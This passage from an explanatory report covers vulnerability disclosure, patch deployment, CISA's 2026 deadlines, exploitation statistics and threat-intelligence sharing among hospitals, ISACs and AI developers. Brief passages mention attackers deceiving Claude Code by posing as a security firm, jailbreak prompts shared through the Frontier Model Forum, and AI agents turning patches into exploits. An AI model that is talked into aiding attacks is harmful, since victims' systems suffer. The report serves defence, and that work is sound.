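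Restricting access to the details makes sense at first, because if a practical attack were published, users would have no fix to install. But the repair might take longer than the flaw can be kept secret. If there is a 1% chance each month that somebody else finds the flaw, the chance over five years is 45%. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

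The group of people who know about the flaw also has to grow much earlier than it did for PHP. Outside cryptographers need enough detail to check the weakness and design a replacement, and equipment makers need years of notice. One compromise is to tell the public which method to stop using, and by when, while keeping the attack secret. That would give operators time to switch, but it would also show everyone with a capable model where to look, much as the hint about PHP did for Chainguard.

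The NSA's involvement makes it even harder to decide whom to tell. The agency has expert cryptographers and a duty to protect US government systems, so it is an obvious organisation to warn. But it also intercepts and decrypts other countries' communications, which gives it a reason to keep some weaknesses secret. Involving independent cryptographers and several national governments would make it harder for any one agency to delay the repair for its own benefit, but it would also mean more people could leak the flaw.

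## Getting fixes installed before the flaw is used

PHP's maintainers published their patch on 21 October 2026, but each website stayed vulnerable until somebody installed it. On 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. It was still unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

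### From the maintainer to the last machine

A PHP patch starts as a change to source code. A distributor such as Debian adapts the change to the versions it supplies, builds an installable package and tests it. Distributors with early notice can finish this work before the patch is public. A company that includes PHP in its own product has to release a new version of that product, and often starts only when the patch comes out.

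The operator then has to find the affected machines, test the update, install it and restart the program. The restart is easy to forget. A running program keeps using the old code in memory, so a server can have the patch on its disk and still be vulnerable.

Much of the delay in installing a fix is waiting. Suppose the hospital's appointment software contains PHP. The software's maker takes 14 days to release a new version, the hospital tests it for three days, and the update then waits 13 days for the monthly maintenance window. Halving the testing time would save a day and a half, while a weekly window would save at least six days. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advises organisations to name one person who can override the normal approval process in an emergency.

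Real delays are often longer than the hospital's 30 days. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws CISA lists as under attack, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days.

### Why publishing a patch reveals the flaw

The obvious patch for the LibreOffice flaw described earlier corrects one faulty length check. Anyone who compares the old and new code can work out from the changed line that a font with too many values will overwrite memory. If the developer publishes only the program and not its source code, an attacker can still compare the two versions with tools that turn machine instructions back into readable code.

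Attackers used patches to develop exploits by hand long before AI, but it took skill and patience. An update may contain hundreds of changes, and the attacker has to find the one that fixes the flaw, work out which input triggers it, and turn a crash into a working exploit. An AI agent can attempt each step and test its own results. CISA (2026) warns that AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation, but doesn't estimate by how much.

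A rise in published exploit code is weak evidence of that effect. The security company VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, and the number of flaws with an exploit in the year they became public rose by 16.5%. But much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work.

### How long attackers take

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) has the most detailed figures for 2026. The company found 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared between January and June.

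| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | January to June 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day the CVE record came out | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year later | 36% | 30% |

These figures count flaws, not attacks, and each flaw is counted in the period when somebody first saw it exploited, however old it is. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) measures time to exploitation from the date the CVE record appears. It uses that date as a stand-in for when defenders learn of the flaw, but the patch may come out earlier or later.

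The median time to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, partly because very old flaws made up a smaller share of the total. The share of flaws exploited within the first month hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so the lower median does not necessarily mean that attackers have become much faster. A clearer change is that fewer flaws were exploited before publication and more were exploited in the month after it. Prompt patching can protect machines against the later group, of which VulnCheck counted 75 in six months, compared with 80 in the whole of 2025.

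Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean time to exploit a flaw at about −7 days, meaning that exploitation begins on average a week before the patch is released. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the mean as 63 days for 2018 and −1 day for 2024, and specifies that the −7 is an estimate for 2025. Extreme cases can skew a mean. If attackers exploited four flaws ten days after the patch and a fifth 75 days before it, the mean would be −7 days, although prompt patching would have helped with four of the five.

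In VulnCheck's 2026 data, 61% of the flaws were first exploited more than a month after publication. An operator who installs every available patch within a month therefore avoids most newly exploited flaws, but is still vulnerable to the ones that attackers exploit earliest.

### Faster patching or fewer exposed machines

Suppose a company has 1,000 machines that anyone on the internet can reach, and patches half of the remaining ones every 10 days:

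*share still exposed = 0.5^(days since the patch ÷ 10)*

If an exploit appears on day 1, 93% of the machines are still exposed, compared with 25% if it appears on day 20. The company could reduce this exposure by patching twice as fast, or by taking some machines off the internet before any flaw becomes known.

| What the company does | Exposed if the exploit appears on day 1 | Exposed if it appears on day 20 |
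|---|---|---|
| Patches half the remaining machines every 10 days | 93% | 25% |
| Patches half every 5 days | 87% | 6% |
| Takes 60% off the internet first, then patches half the rest every 10 days | 37% | 10% |

Taking machines off the internet helps far more than faster patching if the exploit appears early. To get down to 37% on day 1 by patching alone, the company would have to patch half the remaining machines every 17 hours. Faster patching helps more only if the exploit appears after day 13. Reducing exposure is the better first step because nobody knows in advance when the exploit will appear, and no speed of patching helps if it appears before the patch.

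Public websites, however, have to stay reachable from the internet, and content management systems, the programs that run many of them, accounted for a third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's 2026 data. Machines that can't be reached from the internet still need the patch, though less urgently, because an intruder already inside the network can reach them.

The UK's NCSC gave its advice in the same order on 1 December 2026, after two AI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advises organisations first to remove internet access from everything that doesn't need it, and to move many of the remaining systems behind a login service or a private company network. They should patch what is still exposed "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor it continuously for signs of a break-in. If they can't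 scan, patch or monitor an old internet-facing system, they should plan to replace or remove it, and meanwhile assume an intruder may already be inside. The NCSC also considers any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

### Choosing what to fix first

Few organisations could install every patch within hours. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, says large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in October.

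Evidence that attackers are already exploiting a flaw is the strongest reason to fix it first. CISA has published its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue since 2021 to help organisations prioritise these flaws, but the list is incomplete. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines as bait. In the first half of 2026, these recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws, and CISA's list contained only 12 of those 61. VulnCheck publishes a rival list, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap, but an operator would still be unwise to assume that a flaw missing from CISA's list is not being exploited.

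For flaws without such evidence, operators can use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which gives each published flaw a probability, from 0 to 1, that attackers will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. A low score doesn't make a flaw safe to ignore. GCVE's *KEV catalogs*, a comparison of several lists of exploited flaws, includes 227 that currently score below 0.01. Some of these may be old flaws that attackers have largely abandoned. But even if the scores were perfectly accurate, some flaws with low scores would be exploited, because among 100,000 flaws with a true probability of 0.002, attackers would exploit about 200.

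EPSS also can't account for where an operator runs the software or what a break-in would cost. Suppose a flaw in an image viewer on the hospital's laptops scores 0.4, and a break-in through it would cost £10,000. A flaw in the server that staff use to log in from home scores 0.02, and a break-in through it would cost £1 million. If the hospital treats each score as its own chance of a break-in, the expected losses are £4,000 and £20,000, so it should patch the login server first. The hospital's true chance is lower than the score, but the order stays the same if both scores overstate it by about the same factor.

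So far, flaws found with AI have been exploited about as often as flaws overall. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%.

### CISA's new deadlines

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets new patching rules for civilian federal agencies. It came eight days after Executive Order 14409, which led to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The previous directive gave agencies 14 days to fix most newer flaws on CISA's list of exploited flaws. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) instead bases the deadline on whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether the flaw is on that list, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives total or only partial control.

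The 16 possible combinations of answers lead to five outcomes.

| Deadline | A combination that leads to it |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | On the exploited list; gives total control |
| 3 days | On the exploited list; reachable from outside; attackers can automate it; gives partial control |
| 14 days | On the exploited list; reachable from outside; attackers can't automate it; gives partial control |
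| 60 days | Not on the list; not reachable from outside; attackers can automate it; gives partial control |
| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. When CISA tried the rules on one large agency's flaws, only 1% fell into the three-day category and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. The directive's main advantage over a flat deadline is that staff can put off most flaws and concentrate on the few that need attention this week.

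In the GeoServer break-in of 2024, the attackers entered the second server nine days after CISA listed the flaw, while the breached agency was still within its deadline for fixing it. Attackers were exploiting the flaw on internet-facing servers, and the exploit was easy to automate, so the new directive would have required a fix within three days. If CISA had also classed the flaw as giving attackers total control, the breached agency would have had to look for intruders, and might have found the ones already in its network.

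Checking for intruders complicates patching, because restarting a machine erases the evidence in its memory. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes guidance for agencies to collect this evidence before they patch, within 24 hours of the flaw appearing on the list. Many agencies have small security teams, some of which may not be used to this work.

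Taking a machine off the internet can lengthen its deadline, which gives agencies a reason to take the step that helps most against early exploits. According to Tenable, however, a flaw on the exploited list that gives an attacker total control has a three-day deadline whether or not the machine is on the internet. Cybersecurity Dive points out that a manufacturer may need more than three days to write a patch, which could force an agency to disconnect a system it depends on. CISA says it is confident that agencies can meet the deadlines, and it will review them every year to decide whether to shorten them further.

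The directive also affects companies that supply the government. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US agencies, says the monthly scans most of its suppliers run are no longer sufficient. A supplier that scans once a month could learn of a flaw weeks after a three-day deadline had passed.

### When the patch has to wait

An operator who can't patch yet can sometimes block the attack. A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website and rejects those that match a known attack, as the filters for the PHP flaws did. A filter can go live within minutes, without a restart. But an attacker may find a form of the request that the filter doesn't recognise, or reach the server by a route that avoids the firewall. A filter that is too broad will also block real customers. Having a filter in place makes the patch seem less urgent, so each filter should have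 a deadline for replacing it with the patch.

Old versions of software may never get a patch. PHP's developers helped to provide one for old versions, but most projects don't have the resources to do this for every flaw. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how patching old versions could work in general. The owner of an unsupported system can upgrade it, pay a specialist to adapt each patch, or isolate it. Paying a specialist is cheaper than upgrading for a while, but the owner must pay again for each new flaw, and AI is producing new flaws at a record rate. The NCSC has advised owners to upgrade or replace such systems, according to ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team.

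Some machines can't stop when a patch arrives. Nurses can't restart an infusion pump while it is delivering a drug, and the pump's manufacturer may first need to test that the patch doesn't change the dose. A chemical plant may shut down for maintenance only once a year, so a patch that arrives at a random time waits six months on average. That is longer than open-weight models currently take to catch up with closed ones. Hot patching, which changes a program while it runs, avoids the restart, but only on systems designed to allow it.

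Isolation has to be the main protection for these machines. The hospital can put its pumps on a separate network where they can exchange data only with one drug-management server, then patch each pump between patients. Many industrial operators haven't even put their equipment on a separate network. CircleID's *UK Warns of Rising Cyberattacks on Exposed Industrial Systems* reports that attackers increasingly target industrial equipment connected directly to the internet, and that some intrusions have disrupted physical operations.

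### Automatic updates and the CrowdStrike outage

Automatic updating removes most of the delay, since nobody has to notice the patch, approve it or find time to install it. The NCSC advises automating updates where possible to handle the coming wave of patches, according to The Record. But a bad update also spreads without anyone approving it.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not start up properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Because the file held new rules for detecting attacks rather than a new version of the program, it also reached customers who had chosen to stay one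 version behind as a precaution.

CrowdStrike had sent the file to all these customers at once. If it had started with 1% of the machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million, and the other 99% would have waited perhaps an hour or two for new detection rules. A staged release like this keeps nearly all the speed of automatic updating. It works less well against harm that takes time to appear. In 2020, attackers hid a back door in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, and thousands of organisations installed it without noticing anything wrong.

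The hospital can combine the two approaches. Its laptops and web browsers should update themselves, because one broken laptop matters little and browser makers already release updates in stages. Where two servers share a job, the hospital can update one automatically, watch it for an hour and then update the other. Staff should patch clinical devices by hand. An AI agent could run many of the update tests, but according to Martin, Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A failed update could close an operating theatre, whereas an attacker loses a few dollars of computing when an attack fails.

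### Using the flaw to install the patch

Some machines stay unpatched because their owners can no longer log in to them. According to Zorz, OpenAI has asked whether operators or governments should be able to exploit a vulnerability to patch machines they own or have authority to manage.

The case for letting owners use an exploit to install fixes on their own devices is fairly strong. Suppose a water company has lost the administrator password for 200 routers at remote pumping stations. Sending technicians to all of them would take weeks, and a criminal could use the flaw at any time. But an exploit can crash a router, and network addresses can be reassigned, so the company might break into somebody else's device. It should test the method on a spare router of the same model, confirm each device's serial number before changing anything, and send a technician wherever it can't.

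OpenAI has also described a possible future in which permanent scanning of the whole internet finds flaws and either alerts the site's owner or patches the system directly. Alerting the owner is much safer. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers to remove another worm and install Microsoft's patch, and its traffic clogged the networks it spread through. A government would be more careful, but it still wouldn't know what other software depends on the old version, so it could cause an outage like CrowdStrike's on machines it doesn't run.

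In 2021 the FBI, with a court's permission, removed attackers' back doors from hundreds of mail servers in the United States without asking the owners first, but it did not patch the servers. Removing a back door is unlikely to break anything the owner relies on, whereas a patch might. A government that wants to go further could ask owners to agree in advance to emergency patching, and to name any machines it must leave alone. This would not help with abandoned machines whose owners can't be found, but a court could allow the government to cut off any that are attacking others, which is easier to reverse than changing their software.

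## Exchanging information about attackers

An organisation that hasn't patched a flaw, or doesn't know about it, may still recognise an attacker who exploits it, especially if an earlier victim has described what to look for. Suppose a gang breaks into the hospital from the earlier examples on Monday evening and plans to attack a second hospital on Thursday. The first hospital has three days to pass on what it learned in a form the second can use.

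### From detection to use elsewhere

On Monday, security software at the first hospital detects that the backup account has logged in to nine servers in six minutes. Staff stop the intrusion and find the outside network address the gang used to control the machines.

Before sharing information about an attack, the organisation removes private data. Its logs contain the names of employees and perhaps of patients, which nobody needs to recognise the attackers. US federal agencies must do the same with indicators they share under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* notes that recent reviews by inspectors have found no personal data shared in breach of the act.

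The staff then describe the attack in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format that different security programs can read. It has separate entries for indicators, malicious programs and methods of attack, and for the links between them. In words, the hospital's record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| First indicator | A connection to the network address 203.0.113.45 |
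| Valid | From 21:40 on 1 March to 8 March |
| Confidence | High, because staff saw this address controlling a machine |
| Second indicator | A backup account logs in to more than five servers within ten minutes, outside the nightly backup |
| Valid | From 1 March, with no end date |
| Confidence | Medium, because restoring files after a fault could look the same |
| Link | Both indicate an intruder who entered with a stolen staff password |
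| Suggested response | Suspend the backup account and check every server it reached |
| Who may see it | TLP:AMBER |

The last line uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that limit how far a recipient may share information. Red restricts it to the people who receive it directly. Amber adds colleagues and clients who need to know, and a stricter version leaves out the clients. Green allows a wider community, such as all hospitals, and clear allows anyone. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration* reports that CISA uses the same labels for information about attacks on AI systems. The labels depend on trust, since they don't encrypt anything. A label can also be too strict. If the hospital had chosen red, an analyst at the second hospital couldn't have given the address to the outside company that runs its firewall.

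Organisations usually exchange STIX records over TAXII, a protocol that lets their programs send records to a server and collect those sent by others. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing programme (AIS) works this way. According to CISA's *How to share Cyber Threat Information through AIS*, its server passes each submission to the other participants and leaves out the sender's name by default. Many organisations also use MISP, an open-source platform on which each member keeps its own database and synchronises it with those of other members.

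The first hospital sends its record to the health sector's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership body through which firms in one sector exchange threat intelligence. An analyst there checks that the address doesn't belong to a service that thousands of harmless websites use, and asks other members whether they have seen it.

The second hospital receives the record on Tuesday and blocks the address at its firewall. The other indicator is a rule that needs adjusting, because this hospital restores files most afternoons and an exact copy would raise an alarm each time. Staff exclude the two machines that do the restoring, then run the rule over the past month's login records to see how many false alarms to expect and whether the gang is already in the network.

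On Thursday the gang attacks from a new address. The firewall doesn't recognise the address, but the login rule raises an alarm within minutes. The second hospital should then report back. It can use a STIX sighting, which records when and where somebody saw an indicator. The hospital should also mention that the old address never appeared, because an ISAC that hears only about the indicators that worked can't tell which ones are useless.

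### Which information lasts

The old address failed because changing it costs a gang almost nothing. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how much trouble attackers have when defenders learn to recognise them, and called the ranking the pyramid of pain. A simplified version looks like this:

| What defenders recognise | What the attacker must change | How defenders match it |
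|---|---|---|
| The fingerprint of a file | One character of the file | Exact comparison |
| A network address | The rented server | Exact comparison |
| A tool | Enough of the program to look different | Patterns in the program or its traffic |
| A way of behaving | The plan of attack | Comparison with what is normal on that network |

How long an indicator stays useful to other organisations depends on how quickly it reaches them:

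*useful life = time until the attacker changes it − time taken to share it*

If a gang changes its server address once a week, other organisations get five days of protection when sharing takes two days, and none when it takes 20. An AI agent can rent a new server and rewrite its files for every victim, so even instant sharing of the address and file fingerprints would not help the next victim. Attackers used to keep their tools much longer, but AI makes those easier to replace too.

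Information about behaviour stays useful longest because the gang still has to log in somewhere, gain more rights and reach the records server. Criminals' agentic frameworks are noisy, so a rule that flags one account trying 40 machines in a minute would catch many of them, whatever address they used. An attacker can evade the rule by slowing down, but that gives the defenders more time.

However, attackers' behaviour is hard to describe precisely. "Unusual use of a backup account" means different things in different hospitals. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, gives each method a number so that two organisations can be sure they mean the same one, but they still have to work out which logs to search. A language model can draft the search from a written description, and staff can test the draft on old logs before relying on it.

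### How good existing feeds are

Most organisations receive indicators through a threat feed, a list that a vendor or volunteer group updates regularly. The available measurements of these feeds are discouraging.

In *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading commercial vendors. They found almost no overlap between the vendors' indicators, or between those and four large free feeds. Even for 22 attacker groups that both vendors tracked, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4%, depending on indicator type. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the later listing came a month after the earlier one on average.

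If a vendor has only a few per cent of its rival's indicators, the overlap method used earlier to estimate unfound flaws implies that it has only a few per cent of all indicators. The true share is probably higher, because vendors with different customers see different attacks. But a hospital that buys one feed should still assume that the feed is missing most attackers' addresses.

Harm Griffioen and colleagues (2020) tested 24 free feeds, most of them for 14 months, in *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds*. Most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before a feed listed them. Blocking the listed addresses could also cut off large numbers of harmless websites, since many sites can share one address. Both studies predate today's AI agents. Unless the feeds have become much faster since 2020, these delays now do more harm, because attackers can change addresses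 more often.

Even a small error rate can make most of a threat feed's alerts false. Suppose a feed lists 10,000 addresses as malicious and 99% of them are. The other 100 belong to busy cloud services, and a hospital's computers contact each of those addresses 20 times a day. The feed would produce 2,000 false alerts a day, while the 9,900 correct addresses might produce one real alert a month.

The number of indicators shared is also a poor measure of their quality. The Record reports an inspector general's finding that participation in AIS fell from 304 organisations in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the number of indicators shared through it fell by 93%. Most of the drop in indicators happened because a single federal agency, which had supplied much of the volume, stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns. Yet *Cybersecurity* (2025), a report by GAO, the US government's audit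 office, cites a 2023 review which found that federal agencies were sharing threat information in a timely and adequate way. Agencies can satisfy the law while sharing little that is useful.

The 2022 figures are out of date. LMG Security, a consultancy, says that AIS expanded dramatically in 2023 and 2024. CISA says it had intended to keep AIS running during a two-year move to a new system. But DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (September 2025) found no final plan for using AIS after the 2015 act expired.

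### What each channel sees

The US National Council of ISACs has nearly 30 member bodies, according to TechRadar's *Making the case for a unified threat intelligence model*. ISACs know their sectors well. A health ISAC, for example, understands why a hospital can't simply disconnect a drug-management server, and can write its advice accordingly. But an ISAC mainly sees the attacks that its members have noticed and chosen to report.

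Security firms see attacks more directly, because their software runs on clients' machines and records each attack as it happens. They can spot the same gang at a bank and a hospital within an hour. They see fewer of the attacks on organisations that can't afford to hire them, and they sell much of what they learn.

Government agencies can add what they learn from police investigations and from spying on attackers. Much of this is classified, and removing the secret parts takes time. Agencies can also act on a report in ways a private firm can't. CISA (2025) says that sharing information with it may lead to other victims being identified and warned, and to the attackers' servers being disrupted.

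AI developers can sometimes watch an attacker prepare, which other organisations cannot do. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026) describes a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse exploits and built up more of them than it could have without AI. The group's eventual targets could not have noticed anything at that stage. A developer that sees this activity in its logs can close the accounts, warn the intended victims and describe the method to other defenders.

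This view has large gaps. Each developer sees only its own customers, and an attacker can split a job between different companies' models. Developers may also see a shrinking share of attacks as attackers turn to open-weight models, whose use no developer can monitor.

AI developers can mistake a tester for an attacker. The hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 claimed to be working for a security firm. A developer that shared details of every customer who behaved like these hackers would also report legitimate red teams.

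### Misuse reports and the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish free reports on people who misuse their models. The reports explain methods well but are much less useful for blocking an attack in progress. Anthropic announced the Claude Code campaign about two months after noticing it, and several security researchers complained that the announcement contained no indicators for other organisations to search for. Anthropic had warned affected organisations privately, which was more urgent, but a company that the attackers hit without Anthropic's knowledge had no indicators to check its logs against.

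Misuse reports also can't show how common AI-assisted attacks are. They cover only the cases that a developer caught and then chose to publish.

Developers exchange more sensitive material through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Progress Update* describes an agreement that all its members signed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in AI models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards); threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them; and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum says its members have exchanged all three and have used the agreement to develop guidance on requests that could serve either defence or attack.

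The exchange helps hospitals only indirectly, because most of the categories concern attacks on AI models and no hospital, bank or ISAC belongs to the Forum. For example, if Anthropic finds a prompt that tricks Claude into hacking and tells OpenAI, OpenAI can check whether the same trick works on its own models. Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, isn't a member either. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another, and the Forum says it designed its system to take this into account.

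Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, who testified at the same hearing as Joyce, wants channels to focus on "signal rather than volume" and to build on existing ISACs. His first point fits what buyers of threat intelligence told Bouwman and colleagues, who interviewed 14 security professionals. The buyers worried less about gaps in a feed than about how much of their analysts' time it would take.

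### The planned AI-ISAC and the August letter

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which would share information about AI security threats across all critical sectors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, and would probably help AI companies compare threats and brief the government, which could then alert everyone else. Warnings from developers who see attackers at work could then reach the hospitals those attackers target. But in February 2026, Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that the official, Nick Andersen, knew of no completion date.

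IT-ISAC, the technology sector's centre, saw the plan as proof that the ISAC model had succeeded, but argued for handling AI threats through the existing ISACs. A hospital doesn't need to know whether a person or an AI agent is behind a stolen password, and its ISAC can tell it what to do in either case. But the existing ISACs don't have regular access to what AI developers see. A small AI-ISAC would give them that access by passing on developers' findings, and it wouldn't compete with them for members if it didn't recruit hospitals and banks itself.

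Andersen wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't later set up "a separate, parallel group". But a private body also named AI-ISAC had already opened at the Kennedy Space Center, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, as Muncaster reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026).

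In October 2026 President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force". Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that it will coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). CISA has worked with infrastructure operators for years but has been absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026) in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the group could struggle without CISA's involvement.

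On 27 August 2026, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. It had 127 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Visa, according to IDM's *NAB Joins Global Cyber Defence Call*, and soon more than 150, according to CADE's *Major technology companies call for global push to strengthen cyber defence*. The signatories ask security companies to share threat intelligence and tested instructions for responding to attacks. They also ask governments to strengthen existing channels, and AI companies to share credible threat assessments with governments, security partners and maintainers.

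The letter sets no deadlines and doesn't commit signatories to spending any particular amount, so signing it required little commitment. Its most useful idea is to measure progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work. If the signatories published those figures, readers could judge whether the letter had changed anything.

### How sharing fails

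Sending too many alerts is the easiest way to spoil an exchange. If 40 members each sent 50 alerts a day, every member would receive 2,000. At three minutes each, reading them would take 100 hours a day. AI can sort and summarise alerts, but it also makes them easier to produce. At a March conference covered by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality ISAC warned that members would stop trusting their ISACs if automation lowered the quality of alerts. She also worried that AI analysis could break the "chain of custody", leaving members unable to tell where a claim came from. Summaries should therefore always link to the original record.

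An attacker can also plant a false report. Suppose the gang reports the address of the laboratory that sends the hospital its test results. If the hospital automatically blocks every reported address, the gang has cut off the laboratory without breaking into anything. The hospital should keep a list of addresses that only a person may block, and require confirmation from two independent sources before blocking any others automatically. Independence is hard to check, since three vendors may list the same address because two of them copied the first.

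Requiring a second source delays the response, and the address may be useless by the time one arrives. The hospital can reduce the harm from this delay by raising an alert after the first report and blocking the address after the second.

Some members take information without giving any because the benefits of sharing go to others. Suppose a report costs the first hospital £300 of staff time and has a 1% chance of saving each of 100 other members £5,000. Together, the others gain £5,000 on average, but the hospital gains nothing, so it will stay silent if it considers only its own budget. If every member does the same, the exchange will contain no information. The survey that TechRadar cites suggests that withholding information is common. Over 90% of respondents called sharing very important or critical, but 70% thought they could do more of it.

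Making reports quicker to write is a better way to encourage contributions to an ISAC than expelling members who never contribute, which would punish small organisations that seldom notice anything worth reporting. Showing members who sent each report may also help. Denise Anderson, who runs the health ISAC, recalled that banks in the early days of the financial ISAC didn't want their names on what they shared, which discouraged others. When members could see who was sharing, she said, "they shared more". AIS, by contrast, hides names by default. Anonymity protects a victim from embarrassment but makes the report harder to judge. An ISAC could address both concerns by letting its staff know who sent a report and letting the sender decide whether members see the name.

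Other members would contribute and benefit if they had the staff. Many local governments have fewer than five security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). A team that small can't turn STIX records into detection rules every day. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026), which runs the ISAC for US state and local governments, began a pilot to test whether OpenAI's models can help such teams find weaknesses and decide what to fix first.

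Small organisations may gain more when somebody else acts on the intelligence for them. An internet provider can block a malicious address for every town it serves, and a large ISAC member can lend staff. In 2012, Iran-linked hackers flooded US banks' websites with traffic. They hit a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it shared a name with a large one, and Anderson recalled that other members of the financial ISAC sent staff to help it restart.

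### Comparing lists without showing them

Two hospitals might want to know whether the same gang has attacked them both, but not want to share their full lists of suspicious addresses and messages, because the lists could reveal their suppliers or embarrass them. One common method is to exchange hashes of the entries. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from a piece of data, like the file fingerprints in CISA's reports. The same data always gives the same hash, and there is no practical way to reverse the calculation. If a hash appears on both lists, both hospitals have the same entry.

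Hashing protects data that nobody could guess, such as a long random password that the gang left in its script, but it doesn't protect network addresses. The older and still common format has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and one modern graphics card can hash all of them in about a second. The other hospital can therefore recover every address by looking up the hashes it received in that full set. Staff email addresses are just as exposed, because anyone can guess them from the names on a website.

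If all members mix the same secret into each entry before hashing it, outsiders can no longer test guesses, but any member who knows the secret still can. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, largely solves this problem. In one version, each hospital turns an entry *x* into a number *H(x)* and raises it to a secret power, *a* for the first hospital and *b* for the second. They swap the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. The order makes no difference:

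*(H(x)^a)^b = (H(x)^b)^a*

An entry on both lists therefore gives the same final number, so the hospitals can find matches by comparing these numbers. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to work out the secret powers. Neither hospital can test a guess alone, because it lacks the other's secret.

A dishonest hospital could still add guesses to its own list and see which ones match, so the two organisations should agree on a maximum list length. A limit of 10,000 entries would let the hospital test only about 0.0002% of possible addresses. A limit helps less when there are few plausible answers, for example if the hospital only wants to know which of five suppliers the gang has impersonated.

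All these methods find only exact matches. Changing one character of a file changes its hash completely, and a description of behaviour has no single exact form to compare. The methods can therefore keep only addresses and fingerprints private, and these are the indicators that expire fastest. To share information about behaviour, the hospitals still have to write a description and trust each other with it.

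### From a report to the next test

A red team can base its next exercise on a good report. If the second hospital's red team had received the record on Tuesday, it could have started by checking which of the attacker's steps would work on its own network. The stolen password might fail there because staff need a second proof of identity, but an intruder who got in another way could still misuse the backup account.

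The agent would then repeat the remaining steps on a copy of the network, using harmless files and a different address. This tests whether the defenders recognise the method, since any firewall can block an address it has been given. Suppose the team tries ten variations, with new addresses, rewritten scripts and different speeds. A rule based on the original address catches one, and the login rule catches eight. The two that escape use a slow agent that logs in to one server an hour. The hospital now knows what its next rule has to detect, and can share the improved rule.

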